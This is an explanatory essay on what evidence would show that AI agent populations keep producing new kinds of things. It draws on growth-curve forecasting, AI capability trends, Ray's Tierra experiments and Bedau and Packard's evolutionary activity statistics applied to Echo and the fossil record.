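# What evidence would show that AI agent populations produce open-ended novelty

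## What open-ended novelty is and why early growth can mislead

A system is open-ended if it can keep producing new kinds of things. The standard example is biological evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion microbial species alone, and most scientists believe evolution is still producing new kinds of things today. Other common candidates are languages, legal systems, technology and mathematics. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, machines and chemistry, have spent decades looking for a program that does the same. One disappointing early result came from Tierra, a world of self-copying programs in which every run eventually produced only inconsequential variations.

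A system counts as open-ended here if it keeps producing new kinds of things and nobody has yet found a limit. It is bounded if its output of new kinds levels off, or if it later produces only variations on earlier kinds.

The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that use a trained language model to act without a person directing each step. An agent population is a group of agents that share an environment and affect one another. They send messages and leave behind artifacts, which are lasting objects, such as notes, programs and rules, that other agents can use.

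Suppose a population has produced something new every day for a month. An observer might conclude that novelty will continue, that useful novelty is accumulating, or that the rate of accumulation is rising. These claims are different because a population could produce new things forever without keeping any of them, or accumulate useful ones at a rate that never rises.

### Novelty, diversity, complexity and adaptation

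Novelty is the appearance of something the system has not contained before. Diversity is the number of different kinds present at one time. Researchers disagree about how to measure complexity, but a rough measure is the number of distinct parts in a thing and the connections between them. Adaptation is a fit between a thing and its surroundings that causes the thing to persist or spread.

A café with ten soups on its menu can change the menu's novelty, diversity, complexity or adaptation without changing the other three. If the cook replaces one soup with another that the café has never served, and it is just as elaborate and popular, only novelty increases. If she instead brings back five old recipes alongside the ten, only diversity increases. If she replaces a plain broth with last year's bouillabaisse and sales stay the same, the menu becomes more complex but changes in no other way.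 And if the weather turns cold and she replaces a chilled soup with an old hot one that has as many ingredients and sells better, the menu has only adapted.

Artificial systems can also have one of these properties without the others. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, mentions a program that evolves strings of zeros and ones and favours longer strings. It produces new adaptations for as long as it runs, but none of them are interesting. Packard and colleagues describe a system by Arend Hintze that keeps generating new entities that are statistically very similar. Because of cases like these, researchers ask for adaptive novelty, meaning new things that persist because they are useful in the system and not by chance, and many ask for something more.

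Novelty and complexity are less independent over long periods. The café can make its menu more complex by drawing on the recipe drawer only until it reaches the most elaborate recipe there. Emily Dolson made the general point at York that a system needs change before it can have novelty, and needs novelty before the complexity of its most complex members, or the meaningful diversity of its ecosystem, can keep growing. So complexity eventually stops growing if novelty stops, but novelty can continue without growth in complexity. Bacteria, for example, have kept producing novelty over a long history while staying small and simple. *The MODES Toolbox*, a later paper by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, provides separate measurements of change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity.

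### Three levels of novelty

In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) judge how new a thing is by what an observer would have to rewrite to describe it. They start from a model of the system, which lists the types of thing in it, their variables and their relations. The meta-model is the vocabulary for writing such models, much as a map's key lists the symbols the mapmaker may use.

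Variation is novelty that changes only the value of a variable already in the model, as when a finch's beak gets longer or the price of an existing good changes. Innovation changes the model but keeps its vocabulary, as when a new species enters an ecosystem or a new product enters a market. Emergence changes the vocabulary, as when single cells first form an animal or traders first pool their resources into a company that acts as a unit. A description in terms of cells or traders is then no longer enough, and the observer has to add a new level of organisation.

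In an agent population, rewording a shared note is variation. The first working program in a population that had only ever written notes would be an innovation. If a group of agents came to act as one body, with replaceable members and rules that bound them, that would be emergence to an observer who had modelled only individual agents.

Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it can continually produce innovation or emergence, since any dynamic system produces variation. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor renames these three levels exploratory (variation), expansive (innovation) and transformational (emergence). He counts the ongoing production of useful variations as a kind of open-endedness too, because a fixed space of possibilities can be too vast for evolution to visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. The possible texts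 of language-model agents form such a space, so a population that endlessly writes useful variants of one kind of document is open-ended by Taylor's definition but not by Banzhaf's. Banzhaf's definition is the better guide for forecasting growing complexity, because a population can keep producing variants without ever building on them.

In both schemes, the level of novelty depends on the chosen model, a weakness their inventors admit. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of an extinction, which is variation if the species stays in the model with a population of zero, but can be innovation if the modeller removes the species. An observer who starts with a crude model will classify many changes as innovations.

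### The York and Tokyo lists

The participants at York sorted open-ended evolution into two families, based on what keeps appearing. One is ongoing adaptive novelty, which covers new adaptations, new kinds of entities, major transitions and the evolution of evolvability. The other is ongoing growth of complexity, either in the entities or in their interactions, as when food webs become more complex while the animals stay much the same.

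The categories overlap badly. A new kind of entity may exist because of a new adaptation and may also be more complex than its ancestors, so one event can belong to three categories. Because of this, Packard and colleagues offered a flatter list of four categories after a later workshop in Tokyo.

| Tokyo category | Relation to the York list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions | Merges new adaptations, new kinds of entities and more complex entities | A new species with a new way of feeding |
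| Evolution of evolvability | Also on the York list | A change in how genes vary that makes later useful changes easier to reach |
| Major transitions | Also on the York list | Cells that once reproduced alone become parts of an animal |
| Semantic evolution | New | Users of a photo-sharing site combine old tags and so shift their meaning |

Much depends there on the word "interesting", which Packard and colleagues concede is vague and subjective. They reached no consensus on the best categories and expected others to replace theirs. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report that the field agreed fairly well on the signs of open-ended evolution but less on its causes. However, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on a standard measure in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. *An Information-Theoretic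 Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still reports that no rigorous definition exists.

Open-ended novelty is hard to measure partly because researchers must choose the unit to count, called the component, before they can count new things. A component might be a gene, a species or a document. But an open-ended system should eventually produce things that nobody thought to list. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language-model agents, traces the disagreements over definition to this difficulty.

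### Four growth shapes

Once a researcher has picked a component, the running total of new ones can follow four broad patterns. It can level off, approaching a number it never passes. It can grow ever more slowly but still pass any number if the system runs long enough. It can also grow at a constant rate, or accelerate.

Only a total that levels off contradicts the claim that novelty continues, and only an accelerating total supports the claim that the rate of novelty is rising. Neither claim is about usefulness unless the count excludes useless novelties. Different counts from the same population can also grow differently. For example, the number of documents that agents write can accelerate while the number of new kinds of document levels off.

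Calculating the totals shows how the growth curves differ, though the differences take longer to appear than one might expect. Each formula below gives the total number of components after t days, and all four start at a rate of two new components a day.

| Shape | Total after t days | t = 50 | t = 500 | t = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 1000(1 − e^(−t/500)) | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
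| Slowing without a ceiling | 1000 ln(1 + t/500) | 95 | 693 | 2,398 |
| Steady | 2t | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accelerating | 1000(e^(t/500) − 1) | 105 | 1,718 | about 22 million |

On day 50 the levelling-off total is 95 and the steady total is 100. If components arrive at random at two a day, chance moves the day-50 count by about ten either way, so a gap of five is too small to tell them apart. The forecaster also doesn't know the true starting rate. A steady line of 1.9 a day also reaches 95 on day 50, and until then it stays within little more than one component of the levelling-off curve. By day 500 the steady total is 1,000 and the levelling-off total is 632, but the levelling-off curve is still within a tenth of the curve that slows without reaching a ceiling. By day 5,000 the steady total is ten times the levelling-off one.

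A longer record would settle the question, but how long it must be depends on the 500 in the formulas, a value the forecaster doesn't know.

Growth that speeds up at first is no safer to extrapolate. Many processes follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which accelerates, passes an inflection point and then levels off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why the early part of the curve reveals so little. In the most common version, a quantity y grows at the rate k(1 − y/L)y, where k sets the initial speed and L is the ceiling. While y is a small fraction of L, the term 1 − y/L is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential whatever the value of L, so early data determine k but barely constrain L. Sandberg and colleagues also construct a family of curves in which growth starts to slow only at half the ceiling. In that family, systems with ceilings of a million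 and a billion would grow identically up to 500,000, and even perfect data up to that point could not distinguish them.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. That forecast failed, as did many later forecasts of an imminent peak. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

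A recent case from AI concerns the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks for each new model. It is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR had found horizons doubling every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Their curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, partly because they had chosen it to minimise that error. Yet growth did not slow as the better-fitting curve predicted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis that criticises the measure, reproduces METR's plot with models released up to May 2026,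 and the plot still shows exponential growth. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Ge and colleagues had written that data alone could not rule out either shape, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

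They also suggested how growth can outlast any one S-curve. If overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, the total can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving, and it flattens after the last. We therefore can't tell from a smooth total whether another innovation is coming. In Banzhaf's terms, for growth to last, innovation has to continue once variation on the existing kinds runs out.

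### Every ceiling is a matter of time

No physical system is open-ended in the strict sense. A memory of n on/off cells, for example, has only 2^n possible states. That limit is remote, since 300 cells have more states than the observable universe has atoms. The number of levels that can emerge is limited more tightly. If every entity at one level consists of 100 entities from the level below, an entity five levels up uses ten billion basic units, and a finite world soon runs out of them. Banzhaf and colleagues add that selection has few entities to act on at the top levels, so chance increasingly decides which survive. The computer scientist David Ackley carried this argument further at York, saying that successive major transitions would finally leave a population of one that lives forever.

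Researchers have responded by weakening the requirement. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish theoretically open-ended systems, which can exist only in mathematics, from effectively open-ended ones, which still have room for new kinds at the time in question. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation* (2016) instead requires that a system not repeat itself within the time in which an equivalent isolated system would be expected to return to an earlier state. Taylor and colleagues prefer "on-going" to "perpetual", and point out that no finite observation can establish that a quantity is unbounded. A researcher can report only that it kept growing up to a certain time.

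A forecaster needs to know whether a ceiling will limit growth during the forecast period. In the example above, someone with 50 days of data who wants the total for day 100 can use either the steady or the levelling-off curve, because they give similar totals of 200 and 181. For day 5,000, the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Better evidence than the curve could come, for instance, from statistics on how long components stay in use, or from adding space or memory to see whether the ceiling moves.

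The shape of the growth curve matters in practice because agents now do part of the research that produces the next AI models. If their useful output accelerates, capabilities that look decades away could arrive within a few years; if it levels off, progress will be slower than the present pace suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase.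 The doubled rate is good evidence of acceleration so far. But an S-curve also accelerates until its inflection point, and METR would have seen no bottleneck over the year whether the ceiling was ten times the present level or ten thousand times.

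## Tierra: a burst of digital parasites, then a stall

Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built Tierra at the University of Delaware and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). He wanted to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the geologically sudden appearance of dozens of major animal groups. He wrote the first organism himself rather than trying to recreate the origin of life. Tierra ran long enough for observers to see innovation stall after the early growth. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* traces the field of open-ended evolution to the lack of ongoing innovation in Tierra and similar systems.

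### How Tierra works

The organisms in Tierra are short programs that copy themselves. They share one block of memory, which Ray called the soup, with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running. To reproduce, a program reserves a free block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and then divides, which gives the copy its own processor. No program can write over another's memory, but any program can read and run another's code.

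Random changes almost always break ordinary machine code. Ray reduced this problem in two ways. His language has only 32 instructions and no built-in numbers, so randomly changing one instruction always gives another valid one. Programs also find places in memory by pattern rather than by numerical address. A jump instruction comes with a short pattern made from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, the processor searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, which may be inside a different program, and continues from there. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind wherever their shapes match.

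Mutation comes from three sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and another about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up as those above them are deleted. Programs that generate errors move up faster, so old and faulty programs tend to be deleted first. A program only has to copy itself before the reaper deletes it, and nothing in the system rewards it for being complex.

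### From parasites to cheaters

Ray measured time by the number of instructions the whole system had executed. His ancestor program was 80 instructions long and could only reproduce. Its descendants filled the soup with about 375 programs within 400,000 executed instructions.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so a single flipped bit can turn the first marker into the second. A program with that mutation mistakes the start of the routine for its own end and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring gets only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine. This parasite can't reproduce alone, but if an ancestor is close enough in memory, the parasite finds and runs the ancestor's routine. The parasite reproduces faster than its host because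 it is shorter. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites find no routine to run, generate errors and die, and the hosts recover.

Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. The resistant programs dominated some soups for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. Eventually a 51-instruction parasite got past the resistance. It differed from the original parasite by one change, which replaced one instruction with seven. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

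Hyper-parasites even benefited from being parasitised. One had 80 instructions, 19 of which differed from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs this program's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It overwrites the location and size stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, and from then on that processor copies the hyper-parasite.

The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a soup of closely related programs, in which cooperation could spread. Ray found programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour. At one step, such a program jumps to a pattern at the end of the neighbour's code, and its processor then runs on into the program's own beginning. This let the programs use shorter patterns and so become shorter themselves. Cheaters of only 27 instructions exploited this arrangement by sitting between two cooperating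 programs and capturing the processor as it passed.

The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, according to *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1992). The larger computers Ray used for his long runs could execute that many in less than a day. He had designed none of these relationships, and each was an innovation as Banzhaf and colleagues use the term.

### Where the runs stopped

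What happened later depended on how the system shared out processor time. If every program gets the same amount, shorter programs reproduce sooner, so selection favours them. At a high mutation rate, programs shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions after as few as 300 million executed instructions. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Different runs stopped shrinking at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued, so some had evidently got stuck before reaching the best solution.

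Ray also ran Tierra with each program given processor time in proportion to its length, which removed the advantage of being short. In these size-neutral runs, programs stayed about 80 instructions long until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. The longest of these runs lasted 2.86 billion executed instructions, and the dominant lengths never moved far outside that range, except in two communities that died out soon afterwards.

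Long runs could still produce useful changes. At the end of a 15-billion-instruction run, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. Human programmers use the same technique to save time. Ray had not followed the run closely, so the change may have arisen at any point in it.

He wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* (Ray, 2000) that after a long period of rich adaptation, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought the community had arguably become more complex before that point, but the individual programs generally had not.

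### Measuring complexity

Russell Standish, a computational scientist at the University of New South Wales, tested the claim about individual programs. He measured a program's complexity by how much of it must stay the same to preserve its behavior. Length is a poor measure because a long program may consist mostly of instructions that do nothing.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2003), the complexity of a program x is

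C(x) = s log N − log ω(s, x),

where N is the number of available instructions, s is a length at least as great as the program's, and ω(s, x) is the number of programs of length s that behave like x. With logarithms to base 32, the answer comes out in instructions. Suppose a program has 80 instructions and 20 of them could be anything at all. Then 32^20 programs of that length behave identically, and the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60. Adding useless instructions raises both terms equally and leaves the complexity unchanged.

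To decide when two programs behave alike, Standish took the programs from a long Tierra run, pitted them against one another in pairs and treated those with the same results as equivalent. This left 26 distinct types. Counting every equivalent of each type was impossible, so he explored the programs one or two mutations away and estimated the rest by sampling. This took almost eight years of processor time, or about three months on a large parallel computer. Another method, counting the positions where a mutation could change behaviour, gave similar answers in about three hours.

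He chose a size-neutral run. With equal time slices, every extra instruction slows reproduction, so a failure to become more complex might only mean that the added length slowed reproduction too much. A size-neutral run rules out that explanation. Over six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but none of the 26 types was more complex than the ancestor.

| First appeared (millions of instructions) | Length | Estimated complexity |
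|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70 |
| 2 (the first parasite) | 45 | 37 |
| 359 | 236 | 64 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26 |

The 397-instruction program was five times as long as the ancestor and half as complex. Standish acknowledged that this result depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Contests between pairs could also miss some of what happens among three or more programs. The result covers only individual programs, and Standish later argued that it would be better to measure the complexity of the whole ecosystem, but he knew of no good way to do it.

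### The networked version

Ray responded to the stall by starting from more complex organisms in a more varied world. He noted that much of the growth of complexity on Earth came in a few major transitions, and that the richest evolution followed the transition from single cells to many-celled bodies. At the ATR laboratories in Japan, he built network Tierra around a software equivalent of many-celled life. Each organism was now a program that several processors ran at once, and Ray treated processors that executed different parts of the code as different types of cell.

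The first organism had two types of cell. Two reproductive cells each copied half of the program, and eight sensory cells compared conditions on other computers to choose where the offspring should go. The system ran in the background on office computers and paused when someone touched the keyboard, so the supply of processor time varied by place and hour. Ray hoped that this variation would make sensing worthwhile. The experiment would count as a success if the organisms evolved a third type of cell.

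In the early tests, evolution eliminated the sensory cells, because programs that sent their offspring to random machines did better. Only in November 1997, after repairs to the sensory system, did both cell types survive a long period of evolution. Later the sensory cells split into two groups that did different parts of the job, raising the number of types from two to three. Ray called this a first indication that the system could produce the right kind of complexity. He also admitted that digital evolution had a very limited record, and that no evolving program had ever held more than several thousand bits of genetic information. One additional cell type is a gain, but too little to show that gains would continue.

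### Why Tierra stalled

The most common explanation for the stall is that Tierra's environment is too simple. Memory is uniform and processor time arrives steadily, so programs soon run out of new ways to survive and reproduce. Ray had expected the other programs to make up for this, since each new competitor changes the environment for the rest. The best evidence that the environment matters comes from Avida, a related system in which researchers rewarded programs with extra processor time for doing arithmetic. The programs then became more complex, though people had supplied the tasks. Network Tierra also had a richer environment, but Ray had changed the organisms and the amount of memory at the same time, so its result can't show whether the environment was the cause.

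Selection for speed explains why programs shrank under equal time slices, but not why complexity also failed to grow in Standish's size-neutral run. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, a pilot study, Standish tested whether a mild penalty on length would work better than none by clearing out useless code. He tried eleven settings of the penalty, in runs of up to ten billion instructions. A slight penalty gave the highest complexity, and some programs became more complex than the ancestor, but there was no open-ended growth. He also replaced Tierra's random-number generator, an algorithm that can add no information to the system, with one that drew on physical randomness in the computer. Any difference was probably too small to be statistically significant.

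Tierra may also have stalled because its rules were fixed. Its programs could change how they copied themselves, but the 32 instructions, the memory protection and the reaper stayed as Ray had made them. Taylor argues that open-ended evolution needs "door-opening" states (discoveries that enlarge the space of possible organisms) and that fixed rules can prevent them. But he was writing about Arend Hintze's system and did not test the argument on Tierra.

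Mutation is a fixed rule whose effect is easier to calculate. At Ray's rates, an 80-instruction program has a copying error about once in every 12 to 31 copies, but an 800-instruction program has one in every one to three, so long programs often fail to copy themselves accurately. This probably killed the two communities that died out, whose dominant programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (Guttenberg and Goldenfeld, 2007) reports open-ended growth of complexity in a different simulation and attributes it to genetic operations that work the same way however complex the organism is. Tierra's mutations lacked that property, but this can't explain why complexity failed to grow even among programs short enough to copy reliably.

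The hardest explanation to rule out is that Tierra had too little space or time. The original soup held only a few hundred programs, and one very complex organism might have filled it. Ray was certain that enlarging the soup would not by itself end the stall, but he gave no experiment that varied only its size. Standish pointed out that individual organisms on Earth became little more complex during the first two billion years of life. A run of ten billion instructions may be too short to rule out growth that slow.

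### The forecast from the first phase

Tierra's first billion instructions gave good reason to expect more new kinds of programs, because each new kind had created an opening for the next. Ray, who told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that "innovation was the surprising thing," expected more too. He wrote in 1991 that his programs already exhibited open-ended evolution, and a year later he hoped to bring Tierra to the threshold of a Cambrian explosion and then let complexity and diversity "explode spontaneously".

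A simple count of program lengths would have supported Ray, but many of the programs did nothing new. He recorded 366 different lengths in a run of 526 million instructions and 1,180 in a run of 2.56 billion. The longer run lasted about five times as long and produced about three times as many lengths, so novelty by this measure was slowing but far from stopping. However, an earlier pilot, *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (Standish, 1999), found only 103 distinct behaviours among about 830 programs. Useful inventions also failed to accumulate, since the hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites they had exploited.

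Measuring complexity from the start would have given a better forecast for Standish's size-neutral run, in which no program was ever more complex than the ancestor, but a worse one for the most successful run of his later study. In that later run, three programs more complex than the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million instructions, one of them nearly twice as complex. Only one more appeared in the remaining 99.5% of the run.

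## Echo and the fossil record: the first test for unbounded evolution

A fairer measure than program length in Tierra would count only new things that turn out to be useful, and it would work on both a simulation and the living world. At about the time Ray described Tierra, the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed one in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (1992). They argued that neither novelty nor persistence is enough on its own, because a new gene may be useless and an old one may survive as junk that no organism uses. They therefore measured how persistently a population used its new genes.

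One test of the idea used simulated bugs that search for food. Each bug has 1,024 movement genes, and each gene sets how the bug moves in one situation. Moving uses up food, so a gene that bugs keep using must bring in enough food to replace what it uses up, or it would disappear from the population.

Six years later, in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) turned this into a test that could sort evolving systems into three classes. They now counted presence instead of use, which let them include fossils, since a fossil shows when a family of animals lived but not which genes it relied on. But the count also included things that had lasted by luck, so they needed a way to remove those.

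### Counting how long things last

The researcher first chooses what counts as a component, such as a genotype (one exact version of an organism's genes) or a family of species. Each component has an activity counter that goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists. A genotype's counter therefore keeps rising as long as any organism with that genotype is alive. A component that dies out no longer contributes to the measure.

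Suppose that at step 4 a system contains three components, which have been present for 4, 3 and 1 steps. A fourth component appeared at step 1 but was gone by step 3, so it is not counted.

| Statistic | Definition | Value at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, D | Number of components present | 3 |
| Total cumulative activity | Sum of all the counters | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| Mean cumulative activity | Total activity divided by D | 8/3 = 2.67 |
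| New activity | Sum of the counters that lie between a₀ and a₁, divided by D | 3/3 = 1, if a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 3 |

The window from a₀ to a₁ contains components that have lasted just long enough to have probably proved useful. New activity therefore reflects how fast useful novelties are arriving, while total activity reflects how much has accumulated.

If all three components survive to step 5 and nothing new appears, total activity rises to 11. If instead the oldest dies out and a new component replaces it, the total falls to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, although diversity is still 3. A system can therefore keep producing new components without its total activity growing, if old ones keep dying out.

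### The neutral shadow

To estimate how long components last by luck, Bedau and colleagues run a second population, called the neutral shadow, alongside the real one. Its members have no behaviour. Whenever a creature in the real population is born, a randomly chosen member of the shadow reproduces, and whenever a real creature dies, a randomly chosen member of the shadow dies too. Mutations occur at the same rate as in the real population, and each gives a child a genotype that has never existed before. Because the members that reproduce and die are chosen at random, a genotype in the shadow can last only by luck.

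Bedau and colleagues subtract the shadow's activity from the real system's. If little or nothing remains, they count the system's adaptive activity as zero.

The shadow also determines the window for new activity. Short-lived genotypes make up a larger share of the shadow than of the real population, but the difference reverses as activity increases. At the activity value where the two shares are equal, the difference changes direction, and a genotype that has lasted longer than that has probably done so because it is useful. The window is a narrow band around this value. In one run of Echo, the artificial world that Bedau and colleagues tested, the value was 210,000 time steps and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

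Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* describes two later alternatives: a shadow that researchers regularly reset to match the real population, and a filter that drops short-lived lineages.

### Three classes of evolution

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Adaptive activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero | None |
| 2 | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Bounded |
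| 3 | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Unbounded |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity. In class 3 it grows because the system holds more and more components, even though their average age stays within limits. Total activity could also grow if diversity stayed level and the components got ever older, but Bedau and colleagues had never seen a system do this. (Geb, an artificial world that Channon tested a few years later, did.)

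The class numbering varies between papers. Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that when Bedau presented the work, he added a class for systems whose old components persist but no new ones arise. In that scheme, the top class is class 4.

"Bounded" here means that the number of useful things present at any one time is limited, even if new ones keep appearing. Suppose a café never offers more than ten soups, and each sells well for a while before going out of fashion. The café is in class 2 however long it keeps inventing soups, because it loses popular ones as fast as it gains them.

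### Echo against the fossils

The computer scientist John Holland designed Echo to show how natural selection could create complex structures. Its agents collect resources represented as letters, and their chromosomes consist of the same letters. An agent reproduces once it has gathered enough letters to copy its chromosome. Part of the chromosome encodes tags that other agents can detect, and part encodes hidden conditions. When one agent's condition matches another's tag, the two may fight, trade or mate. Which tags win a fight depends on the opponent, so an agent's success depends on which other agents are around it. Like Ray, Holland wanted the population itself to supply the changing environment.

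Bedau and colleagues varied three settings across the whole range in which Echo's agents could survive: the mutation rate, the probability that nearby agents interact, and a tax that takes resources from agents. With almost no mutation, one genotype fills the world and its counter keeps rising. The same happens in the shadow, so the difference is zero and the run is in class 1. With a mutation rate close to 1, nearly every child has a new genotype, and no genotype lasts long enough to prove useful. Those runs are also in class 1, as are runs in which agents rarely interact and the tax is low.

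Echo did better between these extremes. At moderate mutation rates, with an interaction probability of at least 0.5 and a tax between 0.15 and 0.4, new activity and mean activity both stayed well above the shadow's. The agents were producing useful novelties, but diversity never grew for long, so these runs were in class 2, and no setting produced class 3.

For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two catalogues of fossils, which list when each family of species first and last appeared. Michael Benton's catalogue covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Families are a coarser unit than species, but their fossil record is much more complete. The comparison covered the Phanerozoic, from the Cambrian explosion to the present. Mass extinctions show up clearly in both catalogues. Over the whole period, though, the number of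 families rose, new activity stayed positive and mean activity stayed within limits, which put the biosphere in class 3.

The comparison favoured the fossils. Persistence in Echo counted only beyond what chance could explain, whereas all of the fossil families' persistence counted, because there was no shadow to subtract. Bedau and colleagues argued that a badly adapted family would usually have died out before leaving a trace. This is a reasonable argument that the families were viable, but it doesn't show that the longest-lasting ones were better adapted than the rest. The worlds also differed enormously in size. Echo can have many sites, but these runs used only one, so they can't show whether diversity stopped growing because of Echo's rules or because the world was too small.

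Other artificial systems also failed the test. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* lists several that researchers had tried, including relatives of Tierra and a model of strategies in a repeated game. Only the fossil families had passed before Geb.

Ecolab, one of the systems that failed, is Standish's mathematical model of species that compete, prey on one another and mutate. It can hold more species only if each interacts with a smaller share of the others. But a new species inherits its parent's interactions and is as likely to gain one as to lose one, so that share stays roughly constant and so does diversity. Standish concluded that diversity could keep growing only under different rules, for example if new species did not compete with their parents. Diversity also stopped growing in a version spread over several locations, though at a higher level.

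### How fast is unbounded?

Bedau and colleagues judged long-term trends from finite records, but they also defined their terms exactly. A quantity f is unbounded if

lim (t → ∞) sup f(t) / t > 0,

where sup f(t) is the highest value that f has reached by time t. In other words, its record high must grow at least in proportion to time. A quantity is positive if its average over the whole run stays above zero as the run gets longer.

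The first definition excludes some growth that has no ceiling. The square root of t eventually passes any number, reaching 10 at step 100, 100 at step 10,000 and 1,000 at step 1,000,000. Divided by t, it shrinks towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 at the same steps. A system whose diversity grew this way would fail the test even though its diversity never stopped growing. Two statistics can also fail the test while a third passes. If diversity and mean activity each grow like the square root of t, neither counts as unbounded, but their product, total activity, grows in proportion to t and does.

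The requirement for new activity can exclude even steady progress. A population that makes two useful things a day and never loses one has a diversity of 2t on day t, which grows without bound. If the window for new activity covers things that are 29 to 31 days old, it always holds six things, with a combined activity of 180. New activity is this sum divided by the number of things present, so it falls from 0.9 on day 100 to 0.09 on day 1,000 and 0.009 on day 10,000. Its long-run average is zero, which rules out class 3. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* assigns every system without positive new activity to class 1, which would put this population in the same class as Echo with its mutations switched off.

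To reach class 3, a system must keep adding useful components at a rate that rises with its diversity. A forecaster who only wants to know whether useful components will keep accumulating should look at total activity and the number of new components, without dividing either by diversity.

The statistics also depend on components the researcher chooses in advance, which Bedau and colleagues call the "emergence" problem. They reply that large innovations usually leave traces at other levels. A count of cell types would have jumped when many-celled life appeared, and they saw no such jump in Echo. But this works only if the researcher has chosen a component that the innovation affects. A count of bacterial species might have changed little when the first animals evolved. In an agent population, a researcher who counts new kinds of document could miss the formation of a company whose members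 keep writing the same kinds as before.

### Did life's diversity keep rising?

The biosphere's place in class 3 depends on a rise in diversity that may come partly from sampling bias, because fewer old fossils than recent ones are available to study. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left it for later work.

Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, compiled records of 3.5 million specimens. With older counting methods, they reproduced the steep rise in marine diversity that earlier researchers had seen over roughly the last 145 million years. When they standardised the samples to correct for uneven collecting between periods, they found only a modest rise.

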